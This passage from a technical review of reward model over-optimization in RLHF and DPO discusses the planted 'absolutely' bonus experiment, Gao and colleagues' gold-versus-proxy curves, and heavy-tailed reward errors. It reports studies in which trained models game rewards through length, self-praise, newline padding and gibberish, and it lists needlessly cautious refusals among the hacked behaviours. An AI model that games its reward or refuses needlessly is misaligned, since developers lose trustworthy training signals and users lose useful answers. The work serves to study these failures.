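Common features also have an advantage because they appear on many prompts. If a feature is present in 30% of responses and each prompt gets eight responses, 94% of prompts will have some responses with the feature and some without it. If the reward model favors the feature everywhere, nearly every prompt pushes the policy toward it. Behavior that exploits a reward model error on only one prompt gets much less reinforcement, especially when training uses each prompt only once.

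The remaining difference is whether a series of small improvements leads to the error. An answer can grow one sentence at a time and score slightly higher at each step, so reinforcement learning can move well beyond the lengths that the reference policy usually produces. Gibberish may not be reachable this way. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one kind of gibberish scored far below GPT-5's answers before optimization, so a policy that drifted from good answers toward it would probably lose reward long before it gained any. Their search avoided this problem because it did not have to start from good answers.

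### A planted bias

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* reports an experiment on how quickly reinforcement learning finds a readable feature. The researchers added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward, to any response containing the word "absolutely". They then trained one model that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. The table shows the share of responses that contained the word.

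| Training step | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

At β = 0.001, the bonus is worth 6,810 nats, so the optimal policy would use the word in essentially every response. The delay comes from the learning process. At first, the first model used the word in only about 15 of the 512 responses in a batch, and the second in five. As the word became more common, more samples received the bonus, which probably explains why its use spread slowly at first and then suddenly.

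The reasoning model used the word less at first but learned to exploit it sooner, so starting frequency can't be the only influence on speed. But it still limits speed. If a word initially appeared in one response in a million, the 51,200 responses drawn over 100 steps would have only about a 5% chance of including it, unless other changes in the policy made the word more likely.

The same paper compared policies before and after training without the planted bonus. Answers became about 170 words longer in both models, and the number of bullet points per answer rose by 6.8 in the direct model and 3.1 in the reasoning model. Self-praise, such as calling the response comprehensive, rose by 11 percentage points in the direct model and 22 in the reasoning model, while closing offers of further help rose by 18 and 23 points. A person reading the answers can recognize all of these habits, though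 some of the added length may have been useful.

### Methods that learn without sampling

The argument from sampling does not apply to direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, because they do not sample responses from the policy during training.

Even so, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that length had more influence when the policy had moved less. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. For DPO, they then fitted

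log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = γ · length + error

to new summaries written by each trained policy. The left side shows how much more likely training had made a summary, and the fit shows how much of the variation in that change length can explain.

Length explained more in the smallest model than in the larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when a larger β gave the policy a smaller KL budget, keeping it closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. This fits the idea that the policy uses its first few nats of KL on the feature that takes the least KL to learn. The length effect itself may not shrink with a larger budget, though, because length's share would also fall if the policy kept that effect and learned other things as well.

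Adding a length correction did not solve the problem. The corrected 2.8-billion-parameter model had higher win rates after adjustment for length, but its quality still fell at large KL budgets, and Rafailov and colleagues say the correction might even make over-optimization worse. Length was therefore not the only source of error, but the experiment did not identify the others, which could have been further inherited biases or a drift toward unusual text.

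Direct methods can drift toward unusual text without any reward for it. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, one preferring response A to B and the other preferring B to A, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. DPO's loss depends only on their relative probabilities, so it is lowest when they are equally likely. A policy that gives each 50% reaches this minimum, as does one that gives each the same tiny probability and puts nearly all the rest on a third response, C, which appears in no comparison.

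Rafailov and colleagues saw this happen in a small artificial task with one preference pair. All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data and made the sequences in the pair less likely. The task used a small recurrent network and a few choices, so it provides little evidence about how often the same happens in language models. But it does show that there is no general reason to expect direct methods to reach inherited biases first.

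### When the order can reverse

Even with an ordinary reward model and reinforcement learning, an error can overtake an inherited bias if it is rare but not too rare. In an example from the appendix of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, agreeing responses always score 1, while correcting responses score 0 except for one in a thousand, which scores 10. At β = 2, the average of exp(r/β) is 1.65 for agreement and 1.15 for correction, so agreement becomes more common. But at β = 1, the averages are 2.72 and 23.0, so correction becomes more common.

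The same calculation applies if the one-in-a-thousand response is an off-manifold error. That probability corresponds to only about 7 nats, and such a response would appear many times in a training run with tens of thousands of samples. This kind of reversal becomes more likely if reward errors have heavy tails, meaning that very high scores are rare but not extremely rare. The argument that optimization reaches inherited biases first is strong for 2,000-token gibberish but much weaker for readable oddities that the policy already produces occasionally.

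Some inherited biases may never appear, because the reference policy's answers don't vary in the relevant feature. A reward model may score lists much higher, but optimization can't increase their share if every answer already has one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note that agreement with the user also barely grows when the starting policy is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. In such cases optimization will act on some other feature that does vary, which may or may not reflect another inherited bias.

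*Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained models to reason about charts, describes an apparent exception to the usual order. Part of its reward was a formula that rewarded longer reasoning. Some models padded their reasoning with newlines or repeated characters, usually early in training, and sometimes collapsed and never recovered. The researchers then gave half the length reward at 100 tokens, the full amount only above a higher threshold, and none for more than five newlines in a row.

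The formula rewarded a newline as much as a word of reasoning, so it did not favor readable text. Repetition is also easy to sustain once it has begun, because language models tend to predict that a repeated token will continue. This makes filler much easier for optimization to reach than varied gibberish. A learned reward model might score the filler low, so the case does not directly contradict the argument, but it shows that strange text can appear early when it is easy to produce and the reward does not penalize it.

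A weak KL penalty removes another obstacle. *Back to Basics* (2024) states that optimizing a language model against a reward model without the penalty makes its output less coherent. This doesn't establish when the incoherence begins or whether the reward model scores incoherent output highly.

### What the evidence says about timing

Most reported examples of reward hacking are readable text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes several, such as needlessly cautious refusals and a long-winded answer about Christmas. Zhang and colleagues conclude from earlier work that reward hacking mainly exploits superficial features of meaningful text. These reports support the claim that optimization reaches inherited biases first, but they are a biased sample. Researchers tend to count features they already suspect, and developers may discard runs that collapse into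 nonsense without publishing them.

We also can't tell from a longer answer which kind of error made it longer. Gao and colleagues use length as an example of both a spurious correlation, which comes from a common cause, and an extrapolated correlation. A single run could start with the first error and continue into the second without any visible change in the length trend.

A literature search found no experiment that measured when inherited biases and off-manifold errors each appeared in the same training run. For reinforcement learning, the expected order is therefore based on theory, indirect comparisons and experiments that tracked only readable features. A version of the "absolutely" experiment could test the order more directly. It would add a second, larger bonus for a string that the starting policy almost never writes, then record when each rewarded feature began to spread.

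## What happens as optimization grows stronger

A policy can keep gaining reward after its answers stop improving, whichever reward model error optimization finds first. Finding the point where quality starts to fall would require human ratings at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting those ratings by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

This gold reward model has 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers generated by a policy, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which was not used in the optimization.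 The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

### From the start of the curve to its peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set that policy's average gold reward to 0. The results fit two formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β is not the KL coefficient. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner.

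Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

Suppose best-of-n has the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2. The curve's slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

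| Samples (n) | KL divergence, nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | 0.50 |

Most of the gain comes from the first hundred samples, and the decline after the peak is slow because each extra nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 nats, where the gold reward is 1.8. Gao and colleagues found that α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β was smaller for larger proxies. The peak is very sensitive to β because β appears in the exponent. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 3.1.

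More preference data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data did little. The loss on held-out pairs, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters had less to gain than a smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

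### Selecting on noise and leaving the training distribution

Gao and colleagues explain the curves with two effects. One is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. The expected gold reward of a response with a given proxy score is then

proxy score · Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold reward of 1, and one with a score of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. Half of the gain in proxy score is noise, but the expected gold reward still rises. Noise of this kind can explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it declines.

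The second effect is that the relation between the proxy and gold scores changes as the policy moves, which has to happen for the gold reward to fall. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with an extrapolated correlation, in which the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. In other experiments, they saw optimized policies write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

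Length can also act like noise if it correlates with quality without causing it, so a single feature can slow the gain early in training and cause a loss later. Gao and colleagues expect distribution shift to account for most of the β term, but they did not test this by tracking length or any other feature.

The proxies learned from pairs that the policy wrote, so their training distribution is the policy's own output. Best-of-n also selects only from that output, so a decline does not require strange text. Selecting rare, high-scoring samples of ordinary text is enough, because the proxy has seen few examples like them.

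Choosing from more answers can raise the proxy score while lowering the gold score, as happened with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a readable but wrong answer about a tornado whose winds are full of sharp debris, which had a gold score of −0.34.

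If distribution shift causes the decline, retraining the reward model on fresh labels of the optimized policy's answers should delay it. Retraining would not reduce the loss from noise. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would add βd log k to the final gold reward. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, and they did not run the experiment.

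### Why human raters cannot explain the fall

The best of 30,000 answers to the riddle described a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the usual answer, a sponge. This experiment, like the ensemble tests by Coste and colleagues, treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so any biases the model learned from its own raters count as quality.

The fall in gold reward must therefore come from differences between the proxy and the gold model, not from biases in human judgement. These differences arise because the proxy was trained on a limited number of comparisons and usually has a smaller network. The design doesn't rule out every spurious feature, because the proxy can still learn to reward features that merely accompany a high gold score in those comparisons.

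The experiments on length cover the part that this design leaves out. Singhal and colleagues trained on existing preference data, with whatever biases the labels contained, and measured how much of the reward gain came from one feature. But they had no gold reward to show when quality began to fall. In ordinary RLHF the two errors add up:

proxy − human judgement = (proxy − gold) + (gold − human judgement).

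Gao and colleagues measured the effects of the first bracket. Rater bias toward long answers belongs in the second, and they acknowledge that their setting doesn't capture it. If the gold model has this bias, then by the time a policy reaches its highest gold reward, its quality by human standards may already be declining.

The first bracket may also be too small. All the reward models were GPT-3-style networks, so a proxy and the gold model could share errors that came from the backbone. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real labels.

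### The same shape in later experiments

Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and two similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. A formula quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. With a loose KL budget, the policies did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The preference data came from people, so this decline may include the effects of rater bias, which Gao and colleagues excluded.

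*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that read two stories and write a verdict on which is better. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, and smaller judges learned from its labels. Training raised agreement with the gold labels from 60.0% to 83.2% for a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before deciding.

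The policy trained against this judge reached a gold Elo rating of 803 (Elo is computed from pairwise wins, as in chess) but had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this 302-point drop means the gold evaluator would prefer the policy's earlier version about 85% of the time. Another policy, trained against the same judge before the judge itself had been trained, ended at 542.

A judge of the same size that gave its verdict without reasoning was less accurate on the fixed test, yet its policy peaked at 961. The judges' training methods also differed, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The reversal still supports Lamparth and colleagues' claim that a fixed test set can't establish how a reward model will behave under optimization.

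### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can guarantee a good result when the reward equals true quality plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

A policy could produce responses whose errors exceed t with probability 10/t and otherwise behave like the reference policy. These responses would add at least about 10 points to the average reward, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence this requires when the reference policy's errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability e^(−t) (a light tail).

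| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL with the heavy tail, nats | KL with the light tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Raising the reward by 10 points always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence with the light tail, but the requirement shrinks toward zero with the heavy tail. In the last row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are as good as the reference policy's, so average quality barely changes while the reward rises by 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy exceeds any chosen average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence, so a KL penalty does not necessarily preserve true quality.

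The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, and they note that the problem cannot occur if the reward has an upper limit.

They also prove a reassuring result for light tails. If the error is independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the KL coefficient shrinks. Independence is essential here. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. The very highest scores still go to middling answers with lucky errors, so stricter selection stops improving quality. (Kwa and colleagues state that average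 quality returns to the mean in their version of this example. By calculation it approaches the top of the middling range, one standard deviation above the mean.)

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the theorem can be reconciled with the curves of Gao and colleagues, in which gold reward fell, if answers with large errors also tend to be bad ones. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models they tested.

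### Whether real reward models have such tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. These tests measured the reward rather than its errors, and a light-tailed reward only suggests light-tailed errors.

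Sampling provides little information about the extreme tail, so the study also included a search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against 0.33 for the Llama model's usual responses, and had a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference policy by 13 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02 points.

A better search has since found gibberish that the reward model scores far higher. But even if a text earns 26 extra points and takes roughly 20,000 nats to reach, a policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only 0.26 points on average, at a KL divergence of about 200 nats. For the reward error to be heavy-tailed, large errors would have to be much easier to reach.

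Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To make the tails heavy, they raised the absolute value of each score to a power as high as 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, scores of 1 and 3 become 1 and 6,561. This doesn't change the ranking of responses, so it doesn't change accuracy.

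One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on heavy-tailed rewards and measured quality with a stronger reward model. Despite a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. The score was much more stable with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily. This confirms that heavy-tailed rewards can make a KL penalty fail in practice, but not that developers currently face such rewards.

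### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

In one model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A budget of K nats lets a policy do about as well as picking the best of e^K responses, and the best of N draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the rest. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, this second limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The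 lower of the two limits applies.

The second limit rises very slowly with the amount of data. With p = 1, it is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data. The formula also suggests a KL budget of around log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one brings no further gain.

In this model, a larger budget does no harm either. The proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response that no comparison covers gets only the average score. In practice, gold rewards do fall as the budget grows, which suggests that real proxies score some unfamiliar responses higher than the data justify. The formula describes how high the peak can be, but not the decline after it, which depends on the proxy's errors.

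To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each size of proxy on ten dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M had a clearer advantage over log M.

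The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues enlarged their dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the growth may therefore come from a wider variety of questions. They also tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with labels from a gold model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget of log(pM) nats may not suit it.

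### Weak penalties and unreadable text

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Training settled at a smaller divergence, much as if they had stopped it early. The penalty did raise the proxy's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, which slows divergence even without a penalty.

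On this evidence, the KL penalty protects quality by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, without steering it toward better answers. Kwa and colleagues conclude from their theorems that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

There is little evidence on whether ordinary training ends in unreadable text. The repeated characters in *Chart-RVR* came from a length formula, not a learned reward model, and the models in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* stayed readable despite a very weak penalty. Raychev and colleagues found a large drop in quality ratings, but repetitive plots or overwrought prose could explain it as easily as broken text.

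The over-optimization curves don't show whether stronger optimization produces wrong answers or gibberish, because either can lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues print sample answers only from best-of-n. For their reinforcement-learning runs, which moved much further from the initial policy, they print only scores.
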